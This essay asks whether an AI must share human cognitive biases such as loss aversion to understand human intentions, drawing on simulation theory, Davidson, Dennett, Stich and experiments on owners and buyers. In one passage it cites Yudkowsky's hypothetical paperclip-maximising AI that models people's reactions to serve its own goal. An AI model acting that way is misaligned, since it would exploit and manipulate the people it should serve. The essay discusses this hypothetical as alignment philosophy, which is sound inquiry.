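# Must an AI that understands human intentions share human cognitive biases?

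## What it means to model, reproduce or share a bias

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act on what people want, which is difficult partly because people rarely say in full what they want. An assistant that books travel or manages money has to work out its user's goals from a few instructions and a record of past choices, and both contain mistakes. Some of these mistakes cancel out over time, but others consistently run in the same direction, and psychologists call those cognitive biases. Some people argue that a machine can understand what humans intend only by thinking as humans do, and so must take on human biases. Others reply that a machine can use an accurate description of a bias without having the bias itself.

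*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that assumes people choose what they value, apart from random error, may predict this person's behaviour very well and still wrongly conclude that the person values smoking. More data will not help, because the error is systematic and does not average out. Owain Evans described a harder case in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018). You promise to clean the house, but a friend offers a party at the last minute, and you go. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Behaviour alone cannot answer that without what researchers call a normative assumption, which specifies which parts of behaviour express what a person wants and which parts are mistakes.

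### Intentions, biases and four examples

To model a person's intentions is to have a description of their goals, beliefs and habits of choice that is good enough to predict or explain what they do, and to infer what they were trying to do from what they actually did. Human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would have to model the intentions of strangers in situations that no experimenter had set up.

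A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment or choice from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability). The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts many of the biases on the usual lists, but in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) he defines the word in much the same way, as a systematic discrepancy between people's average judgment and "a true value or norm". Guesses that scatter evenly around the truth are noise rather than bias under this definition, even when individual guesses are far off.

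Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people, and most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a 1/3 chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing something because of money or effort already spent, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

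Loss aversion, which gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, has the most exact formula of the four. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in *Prospect Theory* (1979), where the curve that turns money into subjective value is steeper for losses than for gains. In their 1992 version, a gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λ·x^β. The exponents α and β, when they are below 1, make each further dollar count for less than the one before, and λ (lambda) is the extra weight on losses. Among 25 graduate students, the median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. In the raw answers, the median student wanted a possible win of $202 to accept a 50–50 bet that could lose $100.

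### One bet and three ways to relate to it

A bet on a fair coin wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = +$0.50. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2, with the exponents set to 1 for simplicity) values it at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −2, and declines. The simplification barely changes the result, which is about −2.2 with the 1992 medians for λ and the exponents and the probabilities left at one half.

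A system represents this bias if it has information about the bias that helps predict or explain what people do. Here the information is that this person's λ is 2. The system calculates −2 when it forecasts the person's refusal, and +0.50 when it is choosing for itself. The two numbers are compatible because only the first describes how this person values the bet.

Reproducing a bias means giving biased answers when the task is to predict or imitate people. If someone asks the system to reply as this person would, and it turns the bet down, it has reproduced her loss aversion. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the system would bet for itself. Sharing a bias means being subject to it in one's own judgments and choices. A system that shared her loss aversion would count its own losses double, value the bet at −2 and refuse it despite its positive expected value.

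Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that represents several human biases. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently afterwards. A person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then switches when the thirtieth day arrives. The algorithm uses a number, k, for how steeply the person discounts, and estimates k together with the person's preferences from the choices it observes. It does not need to discount rewards itself to do this.

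Writers often fail to distinguish between modelling, reproducing and sharing a bias. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) calls for AI systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate human cognitive biases", and it matters a great deal which of the three a designer chooses. The relations can also be hard to tell apart from a system's behaviour. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a person will refuse the coin bet. It may have represented her loss aversion, or it may have relied on its own dislike of the bet and assumed that she was the same. Asking the system to choose for itself helps to distinguish these possibilities, as does asking it to predict the choice of someone who minds losses less.

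In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman and Snowberg (2025) surveyed 3,000 people in three representative US samples, using real incentives. They found that around half of the participants were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory samples, had classified 70 to 90% of participants as loss averse. A system that projected its own loss aversion onto everyone, or that had learned "people are loss averse" as a universal rule, would misjudge a large part of the US population.

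Three meta-analyses put the average λ below 2.25, but they differ on how far below. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Two smaller meta-analyses found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One, on consumer brand choice, gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the statistical model, and the other, on financial lotteries, gave 1.31. The coin bet breaks even at a λ of 6/5, or 1.2, so all these averages still predict a refusal, though 1.31 does so only narrowly.

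Researchers disagree about whether people are loss averse over amounts as small as $5. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, re-ran an earlier set of decision tasks after removing features that treated losses differently from gains, such as unequal amounts. The original tasks again produced loss aversion, but the revised tasks produced none for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) objects that earlier sceptical experiments may have confused loss aversion with differences in how people weigh probabilities. The $6 and $5 in the example are best read as an illustration of the arithmetic, since people may need larger stakes before they behave this way.

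### The dispute over what counts as a bias

All of this assumes that refusing the bet is a mistake. Refusing does fail to maximize expected value, but someone who needs their last $5 for dinner has a good reason to refuse. Calling the refusal a "bias" can obscure that reason, because it takes the expected-value standard for granted.

Gigerenzer makes this objection to much of the research on biases. He coined the term "bias bias" for the tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error or none at all. One of his main examples is framing. In the disease problem, the description of the certain option mentions the 200 people who will live but not the other 400, while the gamble's description gives both outcomes. A reader may reasonably infer that at least 200 will live. He reports that when experimenters added that 400 would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared in study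 after study. Similarly, a doctor can say that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. In experiments, speakers mostly chose the survival wording when fewer patients would survive without surgery, so a patient can learn something from the wording about whether to have the operation.

If Gigerenzer is right about the doctor, an assistant that treated the two sentences as interchangeable would follow the logic but miss what the speaker meant. Responding to the wording as people do would then be part of understanding them, not a bias.

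The argument about loss aversion is different because the dispute is partly over the standard itself. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recounts how the psychologist Lola Lopes pointed out in 1981 that people might hesitate over a single coin toss to win $2,000 or lose $1,000, yet accept a hundred such tosses. Expected value favours the bet in both cases, but the risk differs. A single toss of the $6 and $5 coin loses money half the time, while a hundred tosses lose money overall about 18% of the time. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended utility theory against Lopes. Kahneman and Tversky later defended their own standards against Gigerenzer, and called his refusal to impose one standard on everyone "normative agnosticism".

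Gigerenzer says openly that he is taking a side in this debate, so his account of his opponents deserves some caution. He reports that he and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles for signs that violating these logical rules harms people's health, finances or happiness, and found almost none. He concedes in the earlier paper that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. Chapman and Snowberg report that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is a simple lapse of thought.

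AI research has no single definition of a rational agent either, according to the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023). "Rational" may mean reaching the best outcome, reaching a good one quickly, or deciding as a human would. A program that copied every human error would count as rational by the last of these standards. Whether a model counts as "biased" in a test therefore depends on the standard the testers chose.

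### Three strengths of the claim

"Understanding people requires sharing their biases" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The strongest form of the claim is that sharing a bias is logically necessary for understanding an agent that has it. A system that predicted and explained biased choices across many situations, while its own choices kept to the standard, would refute this. The coin bet is a counterexample on a very small scale. A defender will answer that calculating −2 is not yet understanding, and much then depends on what "understand" has to cover. People can serve as counterexamples too. Gigerenzer cites a two-hour course that raised college students' rate of correct answers on a type of probability problem from 10% to 90%, and it would be odd if the students had thereby stopped understanding classmates who still got it wrong. The defender can reply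 that the students remember making the error, but a machine's designers can't say this about the machine unless it once made the error too.

A more modest claim is that a machine could in principle understand people without sharing their biases, but that sharing them is the only practical way for it to learn to do so. This claim has some merit, because Gigerenzer mentions 175 or so biases on Wikipedia's list, and writing each into a model by hand, with its own parameter and exceptions, would take a long time. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) comes near this position when it argues that systems which imitate human behaviour may sensibly imitate human biases as well, though it recommends this as useful and not as the only way. A toy program that handles one bias does not refute the practical claim. A system would count against it if it learned to predict people about as well as systems that imitate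 them, from a comparable amount of data, without picking up the biases in its own choices. Such a system would also refute the claim that sharing biases is logically necessary.

The weakest version of the claim is that systems that learn from human data tend to end up with human biases. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain that statistical learning models take in biases along with the data. They add that programs built on explicit logical rules do not generally show the same biases, although human bias can enter through the rules. Because the claim is about frequency, a single unbiased model would not overturn it. Evidence against it would have to come from many models trained on human data, whose own choices either met the standard or departed from it in ways that people's do not. Evidence for it would give little support to the two stronger claims, because training on human text could leave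 a system with a bias that played no part in its understanding of anyone. Researchers could test this by removing the bias and checking whether the system's predictions of people got worse.

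## Philosophical arguments about whether understanding requires similarity

To predict whether a friend will accept the $6 and $5 coin bet, you could imagine facing it yourself, notice that you would rather refuse, and expect her to do the same. Or you could recall that many people dislike losing money and apply that to her. Imagining the bet works only if you and your friend make decisions in similar ways, whereas the generalization works even if you love gambling. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which method people mostly use. Anyone who thinks a machine must share our biases to understand us can draw on the view that people mostly imagine themselves in the other person's situation.

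### Simulation theory

Simulation theory is the view that we understand others by running our own decision processes on their situation. Its main rival, theory-theory, is the view that we do so by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern form of simulation theory in separate papers in 1986. Alvin Goldman defended it in 1989 and in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006).

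Stich and Nichols (1992) reject simulation theory in *Folk Psychology*, but describe how it would work. Normally, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the systems that control action. Gordon proposed that people can also run the decision-making system "off-line" by disconnecting it from action, feeding it pretend beliefs and desires that match another person's, and treating the resulting decision as a prediction of what that person will do. He noted that chess players report picturing the board from their opponent's side and then deciding what to do.

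Simulation can also be used to infer intentions from behaviour. Stich and Nichols adapt an example of Gordon's in which a stranger comes up to you in a restaurant and speaks in a foreign language. He may think it is the only language you know, or he may want to impress you or make you laugh. You look for beliefs and desires that would have led you to do the same thing, and usually more than one set fits. Gordon's "principle of least pretending" favours the explanation that departs least from your own view of the world. On this account, you rely on the other person's similarity to you both to predict his behaviour and to choose between explanations of it.

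Gordon, Heal and Goldman were writing about people, but their view suggests an argument for sharing biases:

1. People understand each other by running their own decision processes off-line.
2. An off-line run gives the right answer only if the two people's decision processes are alike.
3. Human decision processes are biased.
4. Therefore, anything that understands people in this way must have biased decision processes too.

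The words "in this way" matter because simulation theorists accept that there are other ways. Daniel Dennett objected that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do in the wind, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that simulating something radically unlike yourself does take a theory, but that people are similar enough to each other to manage without one. This is a good defence of simulation theory, but in making it they concede that a mind unlike ours could use a theory to understand us.

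Frank Jackson took the objection further in 1999, arguing that anyone who relies on being similar to other people must assume that people are similar, which is already a piece of theory. One reply is that a machine could benefit from a likeness to people without having any information about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure without knowing any chemistry. The machine's designers, however, would want evidence of the likeness before they trusted its predictions.

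Shaun Gallagher doubted that simulation could be reliable, given how much people's motives and beliefs vary. Simulation theorists answer that perception and reasoning are much the same in everyone, and that people can adjust for other differences, as an actor does when playing a character who would vote for a different candidate. This answer is harder to apply to biases. Chapman and Snowberg found that attitudes to losses vary widely, so a system that shared one person's attitude would still need to adjust for many others. If it can make that adjustment, it is less clear why it would need to have the bias in the first place.

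### Keeping a simulation apart from one's own choices

Simulation theorists think that people understand others' decisions by simulating them with their own decision-making processes, mostly without adopting those decisions. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank wants a beer, believes that he can buy one at Central Café, and goes in. Someone else can imagine having Frank's desire and belief, and reach an imagined decision to go in, without actually going in.

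More often, errors arise because people's own beliefs and preferences affect the simulation. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Simulating someone accurately means "quarantining" your own beliefs and preferences, which takes effort. Goldman counted such egocentric errors in favour of simulation theory, since you would expect them if people use their own minds as the model. In these cases, relying on your own mind also makes you understand someone less well.

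Quarantining deals with the beliefs and desires that go into the decision process, but a bias may be part of the process itself. Suppose your friend's decision-making system counts losses double, and you predict her choice by running yours. You will correctly predict that she refuses the coin bet if your system also counts losses double, but you will wrongly predict that she accepts if it weighs losses and gains equally. The best argument I know for similarity is that anyone who predicts others purely by reusing a single decision process, with no corrections, must share people's biases to predict them correctly.

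Even so, it depends on there being only one decision process. Heal described a mind with two mechanisms that follow the same logical principles, one for real decisions and the other for imagined ones. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft thought this unlikely in humans, partly because two mechanisms are less economical than one and because our imagined decisions draw on our real beliefs. Neither point rules out two mechanisms in a machine. A program could keep a second copy of its decision process and count losses double only in the copy. Whether the copy is a simulation or a theory is debatable, but either way the program would not share the bias.

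Heal also argued, in 2003, that simulation works only where one thought leads to another for a reason. You can simulate someone's decision to call Yama Sushi if you know that she wants sushi and believes she can order it there. But to predict how a drug will affect her, you need information about what the drug does. Anchoring seems more like the drug's effect, because an irrelevant number gives nobody a reason to change their estimate. If so, people need a theory to predict anchoring even in each other, and a machine would have to share only the thinking we do well. Framing is harder to classify. If Gigerenzer is right that the wording of an option carries information, we can simulate people's response to it, but then the response isn't clearly a bias.

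### The theory-theory reply

Stich and Nichols compare the two theories to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel. Theory-theorists think that understanding people is like the calculation, except that we are mostly unaware of the theory we use. One of its rules might be that if someone wants something and believes an action will get it, they will, other things being equal, decide to take that action.

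Goldman objected that philosophers have struggled to state these rules, which is odd if everyone uses them all the time. He also doubted that four-year-olds could have worked out such a theory, let alone all arrived at the same one. Stich and Nichols replied that both points apply equally to grammar. Linguists have not written down the full grammar of any natural language, yet small children learn one quickly and agree with their neighbours about it, and nobody thinks they do this by simulation.

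Gordon argued that simulation is simpler because the decision-making system has to exist anyway, and a separate store of information about people would duplicate it. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation also needs extra machinery to take the system off-line, supply pretend inputs and interpret the output as a prediction. A theory needs the separate information, but it can use the machinery people already have for applying what they know about physical objects. The comparison can be extended to machines. A machine that makes decisions as people do already contains information about people, including their biases, while a machine that decides differently has to learn that information from data.

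Stich and Nichols use "theory" very broadly, to include even connectionist networks (an early name for the kind of neural network behind today's language models), which store information in the strengths of their connections. They count our predictions of other people as based on a theory if the information we use is stored outside the system that makes our own decisions. By this standard, a neural network that predicts loss aversion has a theory of it if it can do so without drawing on the way it makes its own choices, and a simulation of it if it uses the same machinery to predict and to choose.

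They also argue that people mispredict each other's mistakes in ways that simulation cannot explain, a claim that experiments can test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now think that people use both simulation and theory, although they disagree about how much each contributes. If people use any theory to understand each other's errors, then sharing the same cognitive machinery cannot be the only way to understand them.

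### Charity and the intentional stance

Donald Davidson approached the question through language. In the 1970s he asked how an interpreter could make sense of a speaker whose language was completely unfamiliar. The interpreter can see which sentences the speaker accepts, and when, but this depends both on what the words mean and on what the speaker believes. To work out one of these, the interpreter has to assume something about the other. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

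1. An interpreter can work out what people mean and believe only by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly consistent.
2. The interpreter has to judge what is right and consistent by its own standards.
3. Therefore, an interpreter can understand only those who share most of its beliefs and its basic standards of reasoning.

Davidson's account of interpretation would require a machine to agree with us about a great deal, such as that rain is wet and that people who have just eaten are less hungry, but not to share our errors. In one of his examples, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past and he admires the "yawl". Both types of boat have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place. Your friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently. You can consider either possibility because the two of you agree about boats, masts and water, and you don't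 have to confuse the boats yourself.

Sharing an error can make it harder to notice. If two people both believe that a coin is due for tails after five heads, they may predict each other's bets well, but neither will see the other's mistake. An interpreter can also be too charitable and decide that a smoker who wants to quit actually values smoking.

Richard Grandy's "principle of humanity" (1973) comes closer to supporting the view that understanding requires shared biases. Grandy proposed that an interpreter should assume other people's beliefs and desires fit together in much the way its own do. An interpreter following this principle will tend to attribute to others the mistakes it would have made in their position. But an interpreter without those biases could attribute the same mistakes if it had learned in some other way which ones people tend to make. Grandy's principle gives a biased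 interpreter a sensible way to use its biases, but it doesn't show that an unbiased interpreter would fail to understand people.

Dennett also relied on rationality, but he used it to predict behavior. Stephen Stich described Dennett's view in *Could man be an irrational animal?* (1985). On this view, when we attribute beliefs and desires to a person, an animal or an artifact, we treat it as an "intentional system", which believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history, and does what is rational given its beliefs and desires. Making predictions this way is called taking the intentional stance. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. Even its designers can't follow its program well enough to predict its next move, so an opponent does better to work out the best move and assume the computer will play it. This works even though the computer and the opponent choose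 their moves in very different ways.

The intentional stance is least useful where people are biased. If your friend's biases lead her to refuse a favorable coin bet, treating her as someone who always maximizes expected value would lead you to predict that she accepts it. Taken literally, the stance would also imply that people who reason badly have no beliefs. Stich contrasts Aristotle's view that man is a rational animal with psychological experiments in which people reason badly. We easily attribute beliefs to the people in those experiments, so attributing beliefs cannot require perfect rationality.

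Dennett also described a "design stance", in which we predict a thing's behavior from what we know about how it works. If you know that a chess program tends to bring its queen out too early, you can predict that mistake and exploit it without making it yourself. Someone who knows that a friend gives too much weight to losses can predict in the same way that she will refuse a bet.

### Stich's argument from similarity

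Stich gave similarity a larger role in his own account of belief, which he developed in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). On this account, to say that Smith believes that Dewey won the election is roughly to say that Smith is in a state like the one that would lead us to say, sincerely, "Dewey won the election". This leads to a limit on whose beliefs we can describe:

1. To attribute a belief to someone is to say that their state resembles one that we would express in certain words.
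2. Whether the states resemble each other depends partly on what the person would infer from theirs.
3. The more a person's reasoning differs from ours, the fewer of our sentences describe their states.
4. Therefore, we can attribute intelligible beliefs only to minds that reason much as ours do.

Stich's example is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who still says that President McKinley was assassinated but can't say whether he is dead. It is hard to maintain that she believes he was assassinated, and just as hard to find a better description of what she believes. Stich (1979) had raised a related problem in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, arguing that the dispute over animal belief is about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, not about missing details of animal psychology.

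Whether this supports the claim that an AI must share human biases depends on how much similarity "much as ours do" requires. Mrs T no longer connects assassination with death, and that connection is most of what the word means. Someone who has never been tempted by a sunk cost isn't missing anything comparable, because they still know what a ticket is, why people dislike wasting money, and what it is like to be bored by a film. Stich's similarity comes in degrees, and most biases are small differences within a way of reasoning that biased and unbiased people share.

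The argument also concerns which beliefs we can put into our own words, but we can still predict what people will say when we cannot put their beliefs into our words. A nurse who knows Mrs T well can predict how she will answer the next question about McKinley. A defender of the similarity view can reply that the nurse predicts Mrs T without understanding her. The encyclopedia raises a similar issue about Gordon, who argued that we can see something as having a mind only if we can imagine being in its place. Even if he is right, someone who lacked this ability might still be able to predict and explain behaviour with a theory of internal states. That may be enough for an assistant that needs to work out what its user is trying to do.

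### Yudkowsky's separate model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, accepts much of the case that humans understand each other by simulation, but denies that it extends to machines. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he argues that brains are too complicated to understand from scratch, the way we understand gravity or a car, because we would never think of the right hypothesis in a lifetime. We understand each other only because each of us has a very similar brain that we can force into a similar state. He calls this empathy and distinguishes it from sympathy, which is being hurt when you see someone else hurt.

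Yudkowsky argues that an AI could instead predict a human by creating a model separate from its own mind, "maybe with different algorithms". A person who walks into a dark room can't quickly reassign the visual parts of the brain to hearing, but a computer can move its resources from one program to another at any time. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could model people's reactions in detail and use them to achieve that goal, without feeling anything that people felt.

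If such a model is possible, sharing a bias is not logically necessary for understanding it. Whether the model is practical is a separate question, on which Yudkowsky makes two large assumptions. One is that the AI has computing power to spare. An AI that can switch between programs has somewhere to run a model of a person, but that doesn't settle how big the model would have to be. A rough model that gets most choices right might need very little computing power, while one that could follow a stranger through an unfamiliar situation might need much of the same knowledge and reasoning as the AI itself. The AI could share that general knowledge with the model and keep only the differences separate. This would take less computing power, but the separation would no longer be complete.

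He also assumes that the AI can find the right model. He says that humans can't invent good hypotheses about brains from scratch, and an AI that didn't resemble us would face the same problem without our shortcut. The agent he has in mind understands intelligence on an abstract level, which a program that books travel may not. A less capable system would have to learn about people from records of what they have said and done, where mistakes are rarely labeled.

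Yudkowsky also imagined software with distinct programs that an AI could start, stop and swap. A language model uses the same network to predict human text and, after more training, to answer as an assistant. The network may learn to keep its predictions of people separate from its own judgments, but this design doesn't guarantee that, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### Whether modelling people makes one feel as they do

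A later dispute concerns what happens when a system does use the same machinery for itself and for others. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that some empathy arises by default in minds built like those of mammals. In his account, the brain learns a model of the world and a separate "reward model" that estimates how good or bad each situation will be. Because nobody can experience every situation, the reward model has to generalize from past ones. The world model represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because learning every concept twice would be wasteful. The reward model may then rate her pain as bad too, even though it learned only from the person's own pain.

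Millidge estimates that keeping the concepts for oneself and for others completely separate would take at least twice the storage and data. Yudkowsky takes this separation for granted. One commenter on the post suggested that without huge amounts of data and computing power, a learner will reuse its own model of the world for other people, with small corrections. Another thought that an AI might develop separate circuits for modelling humans because its drives and history would be so unlike ours.

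Steven Byrnes disagrees with Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that tofu and feta look alike, but adults who have tasted both don't like feta just because they like tofu, since their brains have learned to tell them apart. Similarly, a person tastes tofu and feels full when they eat it, but not when a friend does. A reward model that at first confused the two situations would soon correct itself. Byrnes accepts that there may be a brief spillover in early childhood, but he thinks lasting empathy needs a specific evolved mechanism.

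In a comment under his post, Millidge agrees that this kind of correction often happens and says that people lose empathy with experience. He suggests that where empathy survives, the brain may have found other uses for the signal, such as sharing a friend's happiness or enjoying a rival's misfortune. He calls the theory "pretty speculative", and neither post reports an experiment that would decide between the two views.

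Millidge and Byrnes agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest, because both distinguish modelling someone from sharing that person's feelings. Millidge thinks a sufficiently powerful agent could simulate your mental state perfectly and feel nothing when you suffer. Byrnes thinks people simulate each other by default, and denies only that this makes them care.

Their dispute is about feelings and motives, but Byrnes's reasoning also suggests when a bias in a system's model of people would spread to its own choices. Suppose a system predicts the choices of loss-averse people and also places its own bets. If it is rewarded for the money it wins, refusing good bets lowers its reward, so training pushes it to separate its own choices from its predictions of theirs. Training that rewards it only for matching what people do provides no such correction.

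### Which version of the claim survives

Argument alone is enough to reject the claim that understanding people with a bias logically requires sharing it. Simulation theorists allow that a different kind of mind could use a theory instead of simulation, and the principle of charity requires an interpreter to share people's true beliefs, not their errors. A defender can still insist that real understanding includes experiencing the bias firsthand. That makes the claim true by definition, but then it doesn't settle whether an unbiased machine could work out what people want.

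The practical claim holds only under certain conditions. If a system has little data about people and already makes decisions much as they do, reusing its own decision process is an efficient way to predict them, and that process includes the biases. With enough data, a system could learn the biases separately and correct for the ways people differ. Philosophical argument cannot settle how much data is enough, which of these approaches a particular training method will produce, or whether systems trained on human data tend to pick up human biases. Those questions require tests of actual systems.

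## Experiments on how people predict each other's errors

People share most of their biases with the people around them, so experiments on people can test whether sharing a bias is enough to predict it. If it is, a student who would refuse the $6 and $5 coin bet should easily predict that most of her classmates would refuse it too. Psychologists have compared predictions like hers with what people actually do and found two common errors. People project, overestimating how much others share their current feelings and desires. They also tend to overestimate how rational others are.

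### Saxe's argument from error

Stich and Nichols were the first to use such errors as evidence against simulation theory. The psychologist Saxe developed the argument in *Against simulation* (2005). If you predict a friend's choice by imagining yourself in her situation and seeing what you would choose, any bias you have will affect the prediction, whether or not you know you have it. If your prediction doesn't show the bias, you must have made it another way, most likely by using your beliefs about how people think.

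Saxe compares this with the way people predict motion. Many people draw an inner tube continuing to curve through the air after it leaves a spiral water slide a foot above the pool, although it would travel straight. Someone who slid a toy tube down a model slide might also misjudge the landing spot, but Saxe expects those errors to fall evenly on both sides of the true spot. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, she argues, they are relying on a simple, incorrect theory. Her argument counts a little too strongly against simulation, because a model can also produce errors in one direction. For example, a dry model of a wet slide would make every toy tube land short.

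She cites evidence that adults expect themselves and others to follow logic and probability theory more closely than they do. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The experiments became famous because people confidently expected others to refuse and were so wrong. Readers who might well have obeyed still expect this.

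In other situations, people are too cynical. Saxe describes a 1999 study by Kruger and Gilovich, who asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouse would claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected even more self-serving answers.

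Children make errors that are hard to explain as projection. In an experiment Ruffman published in 1996, a child and an adult watched someone move a hidden bead from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child knew the bead was green. When the experimenter asked what colour the adult thought it was, most of the four-year-olds said red. A child who projected her own knowledge would have said green, and one who successfully imagined not knowing would have said the adult couldn't tell. The answer "red" makes sense if children believe that people who don't know something get it wrong.

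Saxe also points out that two-year-olds understand that other people can want different things, but take at least another year to understand that others can believe different things. Two-year-olds already have both desires and beliefs of their own, so having a kind of mental state can't be enough to recognise it in someone else.

### Owners and buyers

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) attributes the effect mainly to loss aversion, since selling feels like a loss. Other researchers attribute it to owners' reluctance to sell below the market price. On either account, anyone who receives an object is prone to the effect, so it is a good test of whether people can predict a bias they share.

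In the first study, the experimenter gave Cornell University mugs to about half of a group of students, chosen at random. Owners marked the lowest price at which they would sell, and the other students marked the highest price they would pay. The experimenter then picked a price at random and carried out the trades, so nobody gained by misstating their price. Each student also estimated the average price in the other group. A second study repeated this with different students.

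| | Owners' lowest price | Buyers' estimate of it | Buyers' highest price | Owners' estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (61 students) | $5.40 | $4.06 | $1.56 | $2.93 |
| Second study (43 students) | $6.37 | $4.39 | $1.85 | $3.93 |

Both groups knew that owners would ask for more than buyers would pay, but they estimated the gap at only about 55 to 65% of its real size. Offering $2 for an accurate estimate made no reliable difference. Asking for the estimate first didn't either, so it's unlikely that students were simply anchoring on a price they had just written down.

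Some students in the first study had been taught about the endowment effect in a lecture that described the mug experiment this one was modelled on. They misjudged the other group by $1.54 on average, compared with $1.17 for students who hadn't had the lecture, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers didn't test what the students remembered, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can be told about a bias and still fail to allow for it.

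The third study measured how much money the mistake cost. Twenty-six students acted as buyers' agents, each with $10 to make a single offer for an owner's mug. If the owner accepted, the agent kept the rest of the money, and otherwise the agent got nothing. The agents offered $4.92 on average, but the owners wanted $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. Agents earned 75 cents on average, but would have averaged $2.15 if they had all offered $6.50. Many of them blamed the owners, with comments such as "How can they possibly think anyone would pay them that much for a mug?" In a fourth study, students whose trades had failed rated greed as a more likely explanation of the other person's behaviour than the endowment effect.

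The fourth study also showed that the agents were wrong about themselves. Half of them imagined owning a mug before they made an offer, and thought they would sell it for $5.45. Actual owners wanted $7.38. The agents' offers were close to their own imagined prices, as you would expect if they were using themselves as a model of the owner.

To test this directly, Van Boven and colleagues gave 29 of the 54 agents in their last study a mug to keep. These agents offered $6.24 for someone else's mug, while agents without one offered $5.36. The agents with mugs also imagined setting a higher selling price themselves ($5.91 against $5.06), which seemed to account for much of the difference in offers. Their estimates of what the other owner would accept differed less ($5.35 against $4.90), and that difference could be due to chance. Even the agents with mugs imagined lower selling prices than owners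 in the two previous studies had actually set.

According to *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), people first predict how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. Errors often arise in the first step. The agents tended to overvalue their possessions just as the owners did, but without a mug in their hands they couldn't tell how strong that tendency would be.

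In follow-up work, agents made offers for mugs and learned the owner's price after each one. By the fifth round they were offering nearly enough. When a different object went on sale in the sixth, their offers fell back to where they had started. They had learned that people wanted a lot for mugs, but not that owners overvalue things in general.

### Predicting risky choices

Owners and buyers are in different situations, which makes projection misleading. But people don't seem to project their own choices consistently even when they predict which of two gambles someone else will choose, where predictor and chooser can look at exactly the same options and projection should work quite well.

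In three experiments by Hsee and Weber (1997), people predicted that others would take more risks than they themselves would, whether the options involved gains or losses. The error persisted when people were paid for accuracy, but disappeared when they predicted the choices of a vivid individual instead of an abstract other person.

Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, ran four studies and concluded, somewhat differently, that people predict others' choices to be closer to risk neutrality (choosing by expected value alone) than they are. People typically avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Participants predicted the right direction in each case but underestimated how strongly others would avoid or seek risk. The two papers' findings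 are consistent for situations in which people avoid risk. Where people seek risk, Faro and Rottenstreich's finding implies that we expect others to be more cautious than they are, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that others are bolder than we are.

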